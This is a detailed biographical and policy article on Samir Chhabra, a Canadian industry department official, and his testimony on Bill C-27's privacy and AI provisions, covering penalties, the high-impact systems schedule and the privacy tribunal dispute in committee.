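# Samir Chhabra: The Canadian Official Behind Marketplace and AI Policy Testimony

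## His post, his branch and his earlier career

Samir Chhabra, a Canadian federal public servant, is Director General of the Marketplace Framework Policy Branch at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which parliamentary records call the Department of Industry. The branch advises the government on the general laws that govern business, such as privacy, competition and copyright law, and also works on artificial intelligence. Most public information about Chhabra comes from parliamentary committees. He testified on Bill C-27, the privacy and AI bill that contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) and died in January 2025, and has since answered senators' questions about AI.

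A director general runs one branch of a department and reports to an assistant deputy minister, who runs a group of branches called a sector. The deputy minister, the department's most senior public servant, oversees the sectors and answers to the minister. In May 2025, according to the briefing book ISED (2025) prepared for its incoming ministers, Alexandra Dostal, a senior assistant deputy minister, headed the Strategic Policy Sector, which sets marketplace frameworks, and Philip Jennings had been deputy minister since November 2024.

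The department now serves two ministers, the Minister of Industry and the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. In February 2026 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, told a House committee that privacy and data laws were more the responsibility of the AI minister, Evan Solomon. She answered the questions on competition law herself. Chhabra's branch has files in both ministers' areas.

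### The branch and its laws

Chhabra oversees policy advice on competition, intellectual property, privacy, AI, and corporate and insolvency law, according to his biography in Elevate Festival's *Navigating the AI Frontier*, the programme page for a talk he gave at the Toronto technology festival. In each of these fields except AI, one statute covers nearly every kind of firm. The Competition Act, for example, applies to both bakeries and phone companies, unlike the Telecommunications Act, which applies to telecommunications companies. An OECD biography of Mark Schaan, who once held Chhabra's post, calls such statutes "laws of general economic application".

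A typical corporate law file is Bill C-42, which the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) studied. It proposed a free, searchable public registry of the people who ultimately own federally regulated corporations. Intellectual property includes copyright, the subject of Bill C-244. Wilson Miao, the MP behind that bill, wanted to let people bypass digital locks on products solely to diagnose, maintain or repair them. He told senators that printer makers had put chips in their ink cartridges that shut out cheaper refills (Senate Standing Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy, *Evidence*, 2024). ISED officials appeared before the senators the same day and later sent written answers.

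Competition law gives a better idea of how much choice goes into this kind of drafting. Bill C-59, which implemented parts of the 2023 budget and fall economic statement, removed a rule that stopped the Competition Tribunal from blocking a merger on the basis of market share alone. In the Senate Standing Committee on National Finance's *Evidence* (2024), Martin Simard, ISED's senior director for corporate, insolvency and competition matters, told senators that under that rule the tribunal would have to analyse a merger's effects separately even if it produced a complete monopoly. The branch gives policy advice on such matters, while the Competition Bureau enforces the Act. The bureau's commissioner wanted to go further and write into the law a market-share percentage above which the burden of proof would shift. The government's draft left any such threshold for the courts to work out case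 by case, as American courts had done, but members of Parliament later wrote one into the bill.

The main privacy statute is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), a federal law that governs how private-sector companies collect, use and disclose personal information. It relies heavily on consent, and its best-known weakness is enforcement. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne told the Senate Standing Committee on Banking, Commerce and the Economy in December 2025 that he could neither issue orders nor impose financial penalties for privacy breaches (*Evidence*, 2025). After a joint investigation of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the British regulator fined the company, but he could not. When an organization rejects his recommendations, the dispute can go to the Federal Court, but the court hears it afresh, with new evidence and argument.

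Bill C-27 would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. After it died, the government proposed a narrower change in Bill C-15, the budget bill of November 2025. The bill would create a right to data mobility, letting a person require one organization to transfer their personal information to another if both belonged to the same regulated framework. Dufresne expected the right to apply to banking first. The bill left the safeguards and technical standards to later regulations, and he asked for a say in drafting them. The following month, he repeated to INDU that he supported the right, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada discusses Bill C-15 data-mobility provisions* (2026).

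AI is not an obvious fit for the branch's portfolio. In its 2025 briefing book, ISED put copyright, privacy and data governance under marketplace frameworks, but AI governance under telecommunications and the digital economy. Schaan's biography lists nearly the same fields as Chhabra's but omits AI, which suggests that the branch took on AI late.

AI policy most likely fell to Chhabra's branch because the government chose to write a horizontal law, one that covered AI across all sectors. That law, AIDA, was in the same bill as the replacement for PIPEDA, and the branch already handled privacy policy and rules for every kind of firm. If Ottawa had decided to regulate AI sector by sector, much of the drafting would presumably have gone to the departments responsible for health, transport and finance. AI also raises copyright and privacy questions, such as whether a developer may train a model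 on novels or customer records, so Chhabra would have dealt with AI even without AIDA.

Lobbied Canada, a third-party tracking site, has a page titled *Samir Chhabra* with lobbying entries from February 2024 to July 2026. Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, and Microsoft Canada have the most contacts, with six each, followed by Music Canada with four. The Writers' Union of Canada and Scotiabank are also listed. The page describes everything a client has registered to lobby about, not just what came up with Chhabra, so it is evidence of who approached him but only weak evidence of what they discussed.

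### Earlier career and the Elevate talk

The Elevate Festival biography is also the source for Chhabra's career before the branch. He worked at all three of Canada's central agencies, the bodies that coordinate the rest of the government:

- The Privy Council Office supports the prime minister and cabinet. The Logic's *Mr. Sabia goes back to Ottawa* describes it as the bureaucratic equivalent of the Prime Minister's Office.
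- The Department of Finance prepares the federal budget and advises on taxes and the economy.
- The Treasury Board Secretariat, in its minister's account to a House of Commons committee, sets the rules and gives direction so that the government is well managed.

He also worked at the Department of National Defence and as a private-sector strategy consultant in London, where he advised clients on how they delivered services. Those clients included the Home Office, which is the British interior ministry, and National Health Service hospitals. His career is that of a generalist, and the biography mentions no earlier work on technology or privacy law, though a paragraph written for a festival audience might leave it out.

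The biography gives no dates, earlier job titles or name for the consulting firm, and does not give the order in which he held these jobs. Government listings do not supply these details either. The 2025 briefing book summarizes the deputy ministers' careers, but for the Strategic Policy Sector it names only Dostal and her associate, Kasi McMicking. The date of Chhabra's appointment as director general is unknown.

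His title varies slightly in the transcripts. An entry for 22 May 2024 on openparliament.ca (2024), a site that republishes House debates and committee evidence, lists him as director general of the "Strategy and Innovation Policy Sector". Schaan headed that whole sector as senior assistant deputy minister, so the entry almost certainly abbreviates Chhabra's title rather than recording a different job. By February 2026, INDU's record used the branch title.

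Chhabra's Elevate talk, "Navigating the AI Frontier: Regulation and Responsible AI Adoption", had a 25-minute slot on a Wednesday morning at the St. Lawrence Centre for the Arts. The abstract described a survey of AI regulation and guidance for people and organizations building AI applications, and did not mention Bill C-27. The talk's page gives no year, but it was online by 29 April 2024, so the 2023 festival is the best guess. If so, Chhabra spoke to this technology audience in the same year that INDU began its hearings on the bill.

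### Earlier holders of the post

Committee records name three people who ran the branch before him. Gerard Peets was acting director general during the 41st Parliament, which sat from 2011 to 2015, and testified on Bill C-11, the copyright bill. openparliament.ca lists Paul Halucha as director general in the same Parliament and Mark Schaan in the next one, from 2015 to 2019. The branch handled much the same files then. A transcript on openparliament.ca shows that when a committee reached one bill's changes to the Canada Business Corporations Act, the chair asked Schaan to lead off, with the director for corporate, insolvency and competition policy beside him.

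The post can lead to more senior jobs. By 2024 Peets was an assistant deputy minister at Infrastructure Canada. Schaan became senior assistant deputy minister at ISED and the department's main spokesperson on Bill C-27. Chhabra therefore worked on the bill under a superior who had held his job and knew its files. It is unclear from the records whether anyone else ran the branch between Schaan and Chhabra.

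One official of the branch joked, in a remark recorded on openparliament.ca, that anyone from there would of course talk about sound and visible rules for the market. The official added that small businesses should be able to compete on their merits without abuse from large players. This is about as close as the branch's officials come to stating their principles in public, because of the terms on which they testify.

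### What officials may say to a committee

Witnesses before a House committee have a duty to answer questions. The Liberal MP Iqra Khalid once began reading out the procedure manual's passage on "the obligation of a witness to answer all questions", in an exchange on openparliament.ca. By convention, public servants explain what a bill does, how it fits with existing law and why the government drafted it as it did, but leave it to ministers to defend the policy against alternatives. During the copyright hearings, Peets called a member's question "a policy question that would be more appropriate for the government to answer", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

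The line is harder to keep during clause-by-clause review, when members debate, amend and vote on each clause with officials at the table. On 19 September 2023, shortly before INDU turned to Bill C-27, it was working through a bill on foreign investment. Brian Masse of the New Democrats wanted to add privacy and intellectual property to the factors the government weighs when it reviews a foreign takeover, and Brad Vis, a Conservative, proposed broader wording. A Liberal member asked for the expert's view. Schaan replied that both factors already counted and that singling them out might suggest otherwise (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). Asked whether the amendment was admissible, he said he could not speak to that.

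The minister's parliamentary secretary then asked whether Vis's wording would undermine the general nature of the review, and Schaan said yes. The committee defeated the wording by six votes to five and adopted a Liberal version instead by the same margin. Masse dismissed the concerns about his amendment as straw men. Schaan had stayed within his role by describing only a legal effect, but his description gave one side its argument in a debate decided by one vote. Chhabra would face the same kind of question on the AI bill.

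Besides the AI hearings, transcripts show Chhabra in a supporting role at committee hearings on competition law and data portability. In 2024 the House finance committee considered the competition measures in Bill C-59. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #132 for Finance in the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, Schaan introduces Chhabra and Simard as his colleagues and refers a question to them, which Simard answers. Chhabra is missing from the site's list of people before the committee, so a search of such lists can undercount his appearances.

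Simard's answer to a question about six recommendations from the Commissioner of Competition was typical of how officials talk. On several of them, he set out what the commissioner wanted, explained why "the government didn't go that far", and noted that the commissioner could make his own case to the members, but he never offered his own view. Later in the meeting, Daniel Blaikie, a New Democrat, pressed for a broader rule against greenwashing (misleading environmental claims) because the bill dealt only with claims about products. Schaan answered that the Competition Act deals with deception in a transaction, and he attributed that limit to Parliament's constitutional power over trade and commerce.

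Two years later the government was cutting back greenwashing rules. The Competition Bureau's *Opening statement to the Senate Standing Committee on Banking* (2025) identifies the changes as Division 43 of Bill C-15. On 9 February 2026 Chhabra accompanied Joly to INDU, which was studying parts of that bill. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois complained that companies would no longer need studies to back their environmental claims and that individuals would lose the right to sue. Joly herself replied that the intention behind the old rules had been good, but "the way of doing it was ill-advised".

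## The AI bill and the hearings of autumn 2023

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced Bill C-27 in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. Each of its three main parts contained a new statute. The Library of Parliament's guide to the bill, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), also lists a fourth part, which dealt only with when the bill would take effect.

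Part 1, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced PIPEDA. It kept consent as the basis for collecting personal information but added exceptions, including one for certain business activities. It would have given people the right to have their data deleted and to get an explanation of decisions made by automated systems. It would also have let the Privacy Commissioner order a company to change its practices.

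Part 2 created a tribunal of three to six members to hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties, which the commissioner could only recommend. The government dropped this design in the new privacy bill it introduced in June 2026, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026). The law firm WeirFoulds notes that appeals under that bill would go to the Federal Court.

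Part 3, AIDA, was new. The first two parts reworked a 2020 privacy bill that died when Parliament dissolved the following year. Brian Masse, the New Democrat on INDU, later called putting three acts in one bill "a critical error."

### How AIDA was to work

The law firm Fasken published *Bill C-27*, a copy of the bill marked up against the 2020 version. In that text, AIDA covered AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, which in practice meant the private sector. It did not apply to federal government institutions, or to products controlled by the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

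Most of the duties concerned "high-impact" systems. Anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system commercially would first have had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they had to:

- identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output;
- monitor whether those measures were working;
- keep records of the measures and of the reasons for their assessment;
- publish a plain-language description of the system, if they supplied or ran it;
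- notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property or economic loss. "Biased output" meant output that unjustifiably disadvantaged someone on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. An example would be a program marking down job applicants for being women.

The bill defined high-impact systems as those that met criteria in regulations, which cabinet would write after the bill passed. Regulations would also determine what counted as material harm, when biased output was justified and what the risk measures had to include. The Green MP Elizabeth May complained about this in a House debate recorded on openparliament.ca, asking, "When will we know what the bill means?"

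Champagne defended the bill by arguing that AI was changing quickly and that PIPEDA had lasted two decades because it was flexible. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* called AIDA's framework a first step towards a new regulatory system. Flexibility is a fair reason to leave technical standards to regulation, but a weaker reason to leave out which systems the law covers, because a company could not tell from the bill whether most of the duties applied to it.

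The minister would enforce the bill's rules and could demand records, order an audit at the company's expense and require the company to fix the problems the audit found. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. The minister could also appoint an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would be a senior official in the minister's department, with only the powers the minister delegated.

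AIDA had two levels of fines for companies. Breaching the duties, or obstructing the minister or an auditor, could cost up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to $25 million or 5% for the most serious offences, such as knowingly building a system with illegally obtained personal information, or recklessly releasing one that then caused serious harm. The bill also provided for administrative penalties, which do not require a prosecution, but left their amounts to regulation. The government was asking Parliament to approve the fines before anyone had written the detailed rules they would enforce.

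The bill allowed prison terms of up to five years less a day for individuals, but only for the gravest offences, which required knowledge, recklessness or an intent to defraud. Rick Perkins, the Conservative industry critic, overstated the risk when he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the bill could jail an academic whose system a company commercialized years later.

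### The minister's amendments

Champagne opened INDU's study of the bill on 26 September 2023 by announcing eight amendments. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*, three of them concern privacy. They would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, strengthen protection of children's privacy and give the commissioner more flexibility to settle cases by agreement with companies.

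The other five concerned AIDA. Champagne sent the committee their full text on 28 November, in a letter from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) with a guide to the changes. The most important one replaced the missing definition with a schedule of uses. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

1. Employment decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal.
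2. Decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and with what priority.
3. Using biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. Moderating content on online platforms such as search engines and social media, or deciding how prominently to show it.
5. Health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which Health Canada already regulated.
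6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people in a case.
7. Helping police and other peace officers to carry out their law enforcement duties.

Cabinet could add, change or remove classes by regulation, after considering the severity of the possible harm, who might suffer it and whether another law already dealt with it adequately. The fourth class, which would cover the ranking of posts and videos on social media, was the least expected. Champagne had told members in September that the bill would not regulate systems that decide what music or films people might enjoy.

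The remaining four AI amendments changed who owed which duties and who enforced them:

- **General-purpose systems.** Developers of systems like ChatGPT would have to assess and reduce risks before release, obtain a third-party assessment of their compliance and make their best efforts to ensure that people could identify the output as AI-generated.
- **The value chain.** Those who built a model, those who put a high-impact system on the market and those who ran it would each have their own duties. An operator, for example, would have to shut down a system that had caused serious harm until it had put better safeguards in place, and report the incident.
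- **The commissioner.** The commissioner, instead of the minister, would conduct investigations, with powers to enter business premises and test systems. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one.
- **International alignment.** The definition of an AI system would move closer to the OECD's, and the duties would apply only once a system was on the market or in use, as in the European Union's AI Act.

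The amendments settled May's question about which systems the law would cover, but did not fully specify what the systems' owners would have to do. The new section on releasing a general-purpose system listed nine requirements, and eight of them referred to regulations that did not yet exist. Because the commissioner would remain an ISED official, the amendments only partly addressed the criticism that the department would both promote and police AI. They did not change the fines, but the lower level applied to any breach of sections 6 to 12, so it would now have covered the new duties in those sections.

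### The hearings of 26 September and 17 October

Champagne brought four officials on 26 September: Schaan; Chhabra; Runa Angus, a senior director; and Surdas Mohit, a director. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) list all of them as witnesses but record answers only from the minister and Schaan. The chair welcomed Chhabra by name, but openparliament.ca omits him from its list of people before the committee because he did not speak.

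The dispute over the amendments began at that meeting, when Champagne mentioned amendments "that we are proposing to the bill" and Masse interrupted to ask whether drafts existed or whether these were still ideas. Two days later the committee ordered the minister to produce the amendments. He replied on 3 October with a more detailed description and said that his officials were still drafting them with the Department of Justice.

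When the officials returned without him on 17 October, Perkins first asked Schaan which words would change in the CPPA's purpose clause. That clause recognized both individuals' right to privacy and organizations' need to use personal information. Schaan said the drafters would probably insert "fundamental" before "right", and that organizations' needs could not be met at the expense of that right. Perkins replied that the amendment would not contain those words. He had a point, since a court would interpret the clause rather than Schaan's explanation of it.

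Perkins then moved to suspend all hearings on the bill until the minister and his deputy had appeared and the government had produced the drafts. He argued that the dozens of witnesses about to testify could not give useful advice on wording they had not seen. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, thought the minister's letter was more informative than "the legalese of actual amendments". He tried to end the debate but lost by six votes to five. After more than an hour, Masse narrowed the motion to a demand for the three privacy amendments by 20 October, leaving the AI amendments until the hearings turned to AIDA. The committee passed the narrower motion unanimously.

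This left half an hour for questions. Schaan answered nearly all of them, on subjects including Quebec's privacy law, copyright and the government's new voluntary code for generative AI. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, asked for a yes or no on whether the Privacy Commissioner had recommended a fundamental right to privacy before the government drafted the bill. Schaan said only that the department had consulted the commissioner before introducing the bill.

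### Chhabra's answers on penalties

Chhabra spoke near the end of the meeting, after Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal, asked about the penalties under both the CPPA and AIDA. Schaan explained how the CPPA would be enforced and asked Chhabra for the amounts. Chhabra said that the Privacy Commissioner could recommend a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher. He said the maximum was $25 million or 5% for the most serious offences, such as disobeying an order, obstructing an investigation, retaliating against a whistleblower or failing to tell the commissioner about a privacy breach.

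These figures and his examples match the bill. According to Charland and colleagues, only the tribunal could impose the 3% penalty, while the 5% fine required a prosecution and conviction in court. Both would have far exceeded PIPEDA's maximum fine of $100,000. Van Bynen got only half of his answer because nobody returned to AIDA's penalties before the meeting ended.

The "whichever is higher" rule matters most for large firms. A company with global revenue of $20 billion in the year before the penalty would face a maximum of $600 million at the 3% level and $1 billion at the 5% level. A company with revenue of $100 million would face a maximum of $10 million at the lower level, because 3% of its revenue is only $3 million. The percentage exceeds the fixed amount when revenue is above about $333 million for the lower level and $500 million for the higher one.

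Van Bynen asked what would stop a global company from treating such a penalty as a cost of doing business. Schaan stressed that the percentage applied to revenue, not profit. If the $20 billion company made a 10% profit, the $600 million penalty would take nearly a third of that year's profit. He added that the commissioner could also order a company to stop collecting and using personal information, which might worry it more than a fine.

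Chhabra then said that both kinds of penalty "would be the highest in the world". Schaan had just called the administrative ones the strongest in the world, while Champagne had said only "some of the highest" in September. Champagne's claim was the accurate one. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already allowed fines of up to 4% of global revenue. The EU's AI Act, still under negotiation in October 2023, allowed even higher fines when it was adopted in 2024.

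| Law and type of breach | Maximum (whichever is higher) | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CPPA, administrative penalty | $10 million or 3% | $600 million |
| CPPA, gravest offences | $25 million or 5% | $1 billion |
| AIDA, gravest offences | $25 million or 5% | $1 billion |
| GDPR, less serious breaches | €10 million or 2% | $400 million |
| GDPR, more serious breaches | €20 million or 4% | $800 million |
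| EU AI Act, prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% | $1.4 billion |

Chhabra's claim is therefore wrong about the CPPA's administrative penalties, which were lower than the GDPR's maximum. It is more accurate about the offences, because a large company that hid a privacy breach from the regulator risked 5% of its revenue under the CPPA but only 2% under the GDPR. Even this comparison overstates the Canadian bill's severity, because European regulators can impose their fines without a criminal prosecution. For smaller companies, the GDPR's maximum of €20 million, then worth about C$29 million, was higher than the CPPA's maximum for either administrative penalties or offences.

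Champagne made a bigger mistake in September, when he told Perkins that a company that abused the CPPA's exception for legitimate business interests could face penalties "up to imprisonment". The CPPA provided only for fines, and the prison terms were in AIDA.

Chhabra gave only two answers at these two hearings, both on penalties. Angus spoke three times on 17 October, on privacy assessments and the rights of minors, and Mohit did not speak. Schaan was the department's lead witness on the bill in 2023, and he turned to Chhabra, a supporting expert, for details.

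## Clause-by-clause review of Bill C-27 in 2024

INDU began clause-by-clause review of Bill C-27 on 8 April 2024. Schaan led for the department at first, but he missed some of the meetings in late May, and Chhabra, the next most senior official, answered most of the questions in his place. Nearly all of them concerned privacy. When the committee returned to the bill after the summer, it was still on clause 2, which would have enacted the CPPA, and AIDA came much later in the bill.

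### The officials at the table

Schaan, Chhabra and Runa Angus attended the first meeting, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The chair, Joël Lightbound, told them the committee had set aside April and May for the review. Before he could call clause 2, members debated a Conservative motion to hold four meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, asked whether the aim was to delay the bill. Brad Vis replied that he had moved the motion in good faith, and the committee defeated it seven to four.

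Schaan continued to lead through April. On the 29th, Brian Masse asked how teenagers could control their own data if the law treated everyone under 18 as a minor. Schaan explained the clause that let capable minors exercise their rights themselves (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #120 for Industry, Science and Technology*). A week later, Schaan joined by video while Chhabra and Angus attended in person (openparliament.ca, 2024). Rick Perkins told the two remaining officials, "We'll muddle through, I'm sure," when Schaan was absent on 22 May.

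The table lists nine of the meetings that had the bill on the agenda. Each amendment's label identifies the party that proposed it, so CPC-9 is a Conservative amendment. The only account of the 15 April meeting is The Wire Report's *INDU committee takes out “accepted practices” language from C-27* (2024), which mentions ISED officials without naming them.

| Date (2024) | ISED officials | Under debate in clause 2 |
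|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Schaan, Chhabra, Angus | First government amendment, a technical change |
| 15 April | Not named | Removal of the words "accepted practices" |
| 29 April | Schaan, Chhabra, Angus | CPC-4, the age of minors |
| 6 May | Schaan (by video), Chhabra, Angus | CPC-7, the definition of "sensitive" |
| 22 May | Chhabra, Angus | CPC-7 and CPC-8 adopted; CPC-9, the tribunal |
| 27 May | Schaan, Chhabra, Angus | CPC-9 and a change to it |
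| 29 May | Chhabra, Angus | CPC-9 and the same change |
| 19 September | Chhabra, Angus | CPC-9 pending, but members debated other business |
| 26 September | Chhabra, Angus | CPC-9, after other business |

Chhabra was therefore the senior official at four of these meetings. The transcripts contain no reason for Schaan's absences and no mention of a handover. When Schaan returned on 27 May, he again answered most of the questions.

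Records from late May list Chhabra under Schaan's sector instead of his own branch, but only the label had changed. On 27 May, Lightbound introduced all three officials under the sector's name, and by September Chhabra was listed under his branch again.

### Sensitive information and significant impact

Chhabra's first substantial answer on 22 May concerned CPC-7, Vis's amendment to define "sensitive" information. The sensitivity of information affected how explicitly a company had to ask for consent. Vis's original version listed categories such as health, religion, passwords and financial data, and anything on the list would always have been sensitive. After a week of talks between the parties, Perkins proposed that sensitive information "may include" these categories and added location data to the list.

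Masse said members had faced heavy lobbying on the point and asked the officials to explain the word "may" for the record. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 124* (2024), Chhabra said the list would guide the Privacy Commissioner without binding him. The commissioner could treat other information as sensitive if the context called for it. He or a court could also decide, probably in rare cases, that some financial data was not sensitive. Chhabra linked this possibility to a Supreme Court decision, *RBC v. Trang*. Masse took this as an answer to worries about "consent fatigue", in which people get so many consent requests that they stop considering them.

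Vis then asked whether the department had met the Canadian Bankers Association before it wrote to the committee on 7 May. Chhabra said there had been no meeting around that date, though the department might have received an email. The committee adopted the definition by eleven votes to none.

The committee passed CPC-8 by the same margin a few minutes later. The CPPA's rules on explaining automated decisions covered those that could have a "significant impact" on people, but the bill did not define the phrase. Perkins proposed defining it as an impact that met "prescribed criteria" and asked the officials to comment. Chhabra agreed with the wording and said that the government would have to set the criteria by regulation. This was the closest his main answers in May came to AI. The amendment left the difficult task of setting the criteria until after the bill had passed, much as AIDA had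 done with high-impact systems.

### The dispute over the privacy tribunal

The committee then reached CPC-9, which took up the rest of its work on the bill that spring. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, wanted to remove the tribunal from the CPPA and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties himself. Under the government's bill, the Commissioner could only recommend penalties to the tribunal, which would also hear appeals from his decisions.

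Williams argued that the tribunal's extra layer of review would slow cases down and give companies a reason to keep fighting instead of settling. He objected to political appointees within the industry minister's portfolio reviewing the decisions of an independent officer of Parliament. He also said that no other G7 country had such a tribunal, and that it could hinder joint investigations with the provinces, like the one into the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Then he asked Chhabra which stakeholders had actively supported the tribunal.

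Chhabra did not name any. He said the department had held more than 30 round tables in 2018, with over 550 participants, and that several stakeholders had objected to one person acting as ombudsman, investigator and judge. Angus later listed six committee witnesses who supported the tribunal; Williams had listed eleven opponents. Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner, was on both lists. Williams read out Denham's testimony that the tribunal would limit the commissioner's independence, while according to Chhabra's notes, she had said that such bodies become expert over time.

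Chhabra's main practical argument for a tribunal was that it would be faster than the courts. Unlike the Federal Court in a PIPEDA case, the tribunal would have to defer to the commissioner, and nobody could appeal its decision. A court could only conduct a judicial review of whether the tribunal had acted lawfully and reasonably. Turnbull asked how much time this had saved in other countries. Chhabra could answer only "in the most general sense", but said that the first level of court alone took up to two years.

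Chhabra said that without the tribunal, each appeal to the courts would start over, as it did under PIPEDA. But according to the minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Williams's amendment, CPC-9, replaced the bill's appeal provisions with a section on judicial review of the commissioner's decisions, the same narrow procedure that Chhabra had praised as quick. Williams did not point out that Chhabra was comparing the tribunal with the existing law instead of with the amendment.

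Chhabra also said that about 50 cases had gone from the commissioner to court since 2003, and that the courts had disagreed with the commissioner in 70% of them. Williams had just said, citing the commissioner's office, that courts had taken issue with one ruling in 40 years. The two sides may have been counting different things, and nobody reconciled the numbers. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked for a list of the judgments.

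Garon also called it "completely illogical" for the department to cite the Federal Court's rulings against the commissioner as a reason for a new tribunal while saying that the court lacked expertise in privacy. Chhabra replied that a tribunal would hear every privacy case and learn from them, whereas a court case could go to any judge. That is a reasonable argument for specialization, but it does not explain why the court's past rulings should count against the commissioner.

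Garon then read out a clause letting the tribunal substitute its own decision for the commissioner's. Angus explained that the tribunal could overturn the commissioner's findings of fact only for a "palpable and overriding error" but would decide questions of law for itself, so the deference Chhabra had described applied only to findings of fact. At the end of the meeting, Chhabra told Perkins that the tribunal was responsible only for setting penalties, although he had told Garon earlier that it would also hear appeals.

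Chhabra said that removing the tribunal would be "inconsistent with the current commissioner's recommendations". Angus explained that none of the 15 recommendations published by the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked for its removal. But Perkins read out testimony from October 2023 in which Dufresne had offered two ways to avoid a longer and more expensive process. The tribunal's decisions could go straight to the Federal Court of Appeal, or his office could issue fines, subject to review by the Federal Court, with no new tribunal. CPC-9 closely resembled the second option, so Chhabra's statement was wrong. He had a better point when he quoted Dufresne as saying that large fines might warrant "more procedural fairness".

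Chhabra cited tribunals or similar arrangements in Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Quebec to counter the claim that Canada would be an outlier. His examples show that many systems separate investigation from punishment, but not that they use a body like the one in the bill. He said Australia's commissioner seeks penalties from a court. Quebec's regulator has separate divisions within one organization. The British regulator can fine companies itself, as it did with 23andMe.

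When Vis pressed him on this on 29 May, Chhabra accepted that some countries keep both functions in one body (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 126*, 2024). He thought this would be very difficult in Canada, partly because the Privacy Commissioner also oversees the law on how the government handles personal information. He said that without a tribunal, there was an "extremely high likelihood" that courts would overturn the commissioner's decisions on constitutional grounds or for lack of impartiality, leaving Canada with "a toothless regulator".

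That was his strongest claim for the tribunal, and the government undercut it by leaving the tribunal out of its June 2026 privacy bill.

Vis also raised the Alberta privacy commissioner's worry about joint investigations. Chhabra acknowledged "multiple perspectives" but said an informed reading of the bill showed no effect on such investigations. When Vis complained that half of a six-member tribunal might know nothing about privacy, Chhabra said experience in technology or other areas of law could be useful. He could not give the commissioner's current budget, though he recalled an increase of more than $20 million over five years and offered to answer in writing.

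Later that afternoon, he said that the officials' testimony "has been very clear" before again describing the tribunal's efficiency (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #126 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

### The right to sue

On 22 May Chhabra pointed out that CPC-9 would unintentionally delete the CPPA's private right of action, which let people sue a company for losses caused by a privacy violation. He told Turnbull that penalties would not compensate victims, and that civil society groups and the commissioner's office had both stressed that the right was important.

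Perkins conceded the mistake at the next meeting and moved a change to CPC-9 that would restore the right. But his version left out the bill's condition that people could sue only after the commissioner or the tribunal had found a violation. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 125* (2024), Schaan warned that this could create a "class-action factory". Chhabra added that the commissioner and the courts might interpret the law differently in similar cases, which would cause "a huge amount of uncertainty" for people and businesses.

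Questioned by Garon, Schaan admitted that the change would not force anyone into a slower or more expensive process. People could still wait for the commissioner's report and use it in court. Masse proposed a compromise that would keep the commissioner as the first step but drop the references to the tribunal. Turnbull said he would not let Perkins's version go forward. The meeting ended without a vote, and the change was still pending in September.

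### The stalemate

The committee spent much of June on a competition bill from the New Democrat leader, Jagmeet Singh. It returned to Bill C-27 on 19 September, but members used the whole meeting to debate motions on a loan program for young entrepreneurs, credit card fees, an invitation to the minister and contracting fraud at ISED. Nobody asked Chhabra or Angus a question. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 134* (2024) also records how each party explained the lack of progress:

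- **Conservatives.** Perkins accused the Liberals of filibustering CPC-9 for five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings. He said the government had drafted the bill so badly that it needed 55 amendments of its own, and should come back with a compromise on the tribunal.
- **Liberals.** Turnbull called the Conservative motions "fishing expeditions" and said he hoped to get to a vote on CPC-9.
- **Bloc Québécois.** Garon thought that the Conservatives were trying to fill the committee's schedule. He wanted to split the bill and pass the privacy part, because some provinces were waiting for it before they changed their own laws.
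- **New Democrats.** Masse also favoured a split. He wanted to settle the tribunal question, send the privacy part to the Senate and decide about AI later.

Perkins's count of meetings looks too high. Three is more likely, because Williams moved CPC-9 only on 22 May and the committee had turned to Singh's bill by 3 June. But the Liberals did have a reason to keep talking, since they had five votes to the opposition's six and both Garon and Masse had doubts about the tribunal. Under House rules, a committee chair generally cannot end a debate while members still want to speak. The Conservatives also repeatedly moved motions on other subjects, so both parties contributed to the delay.

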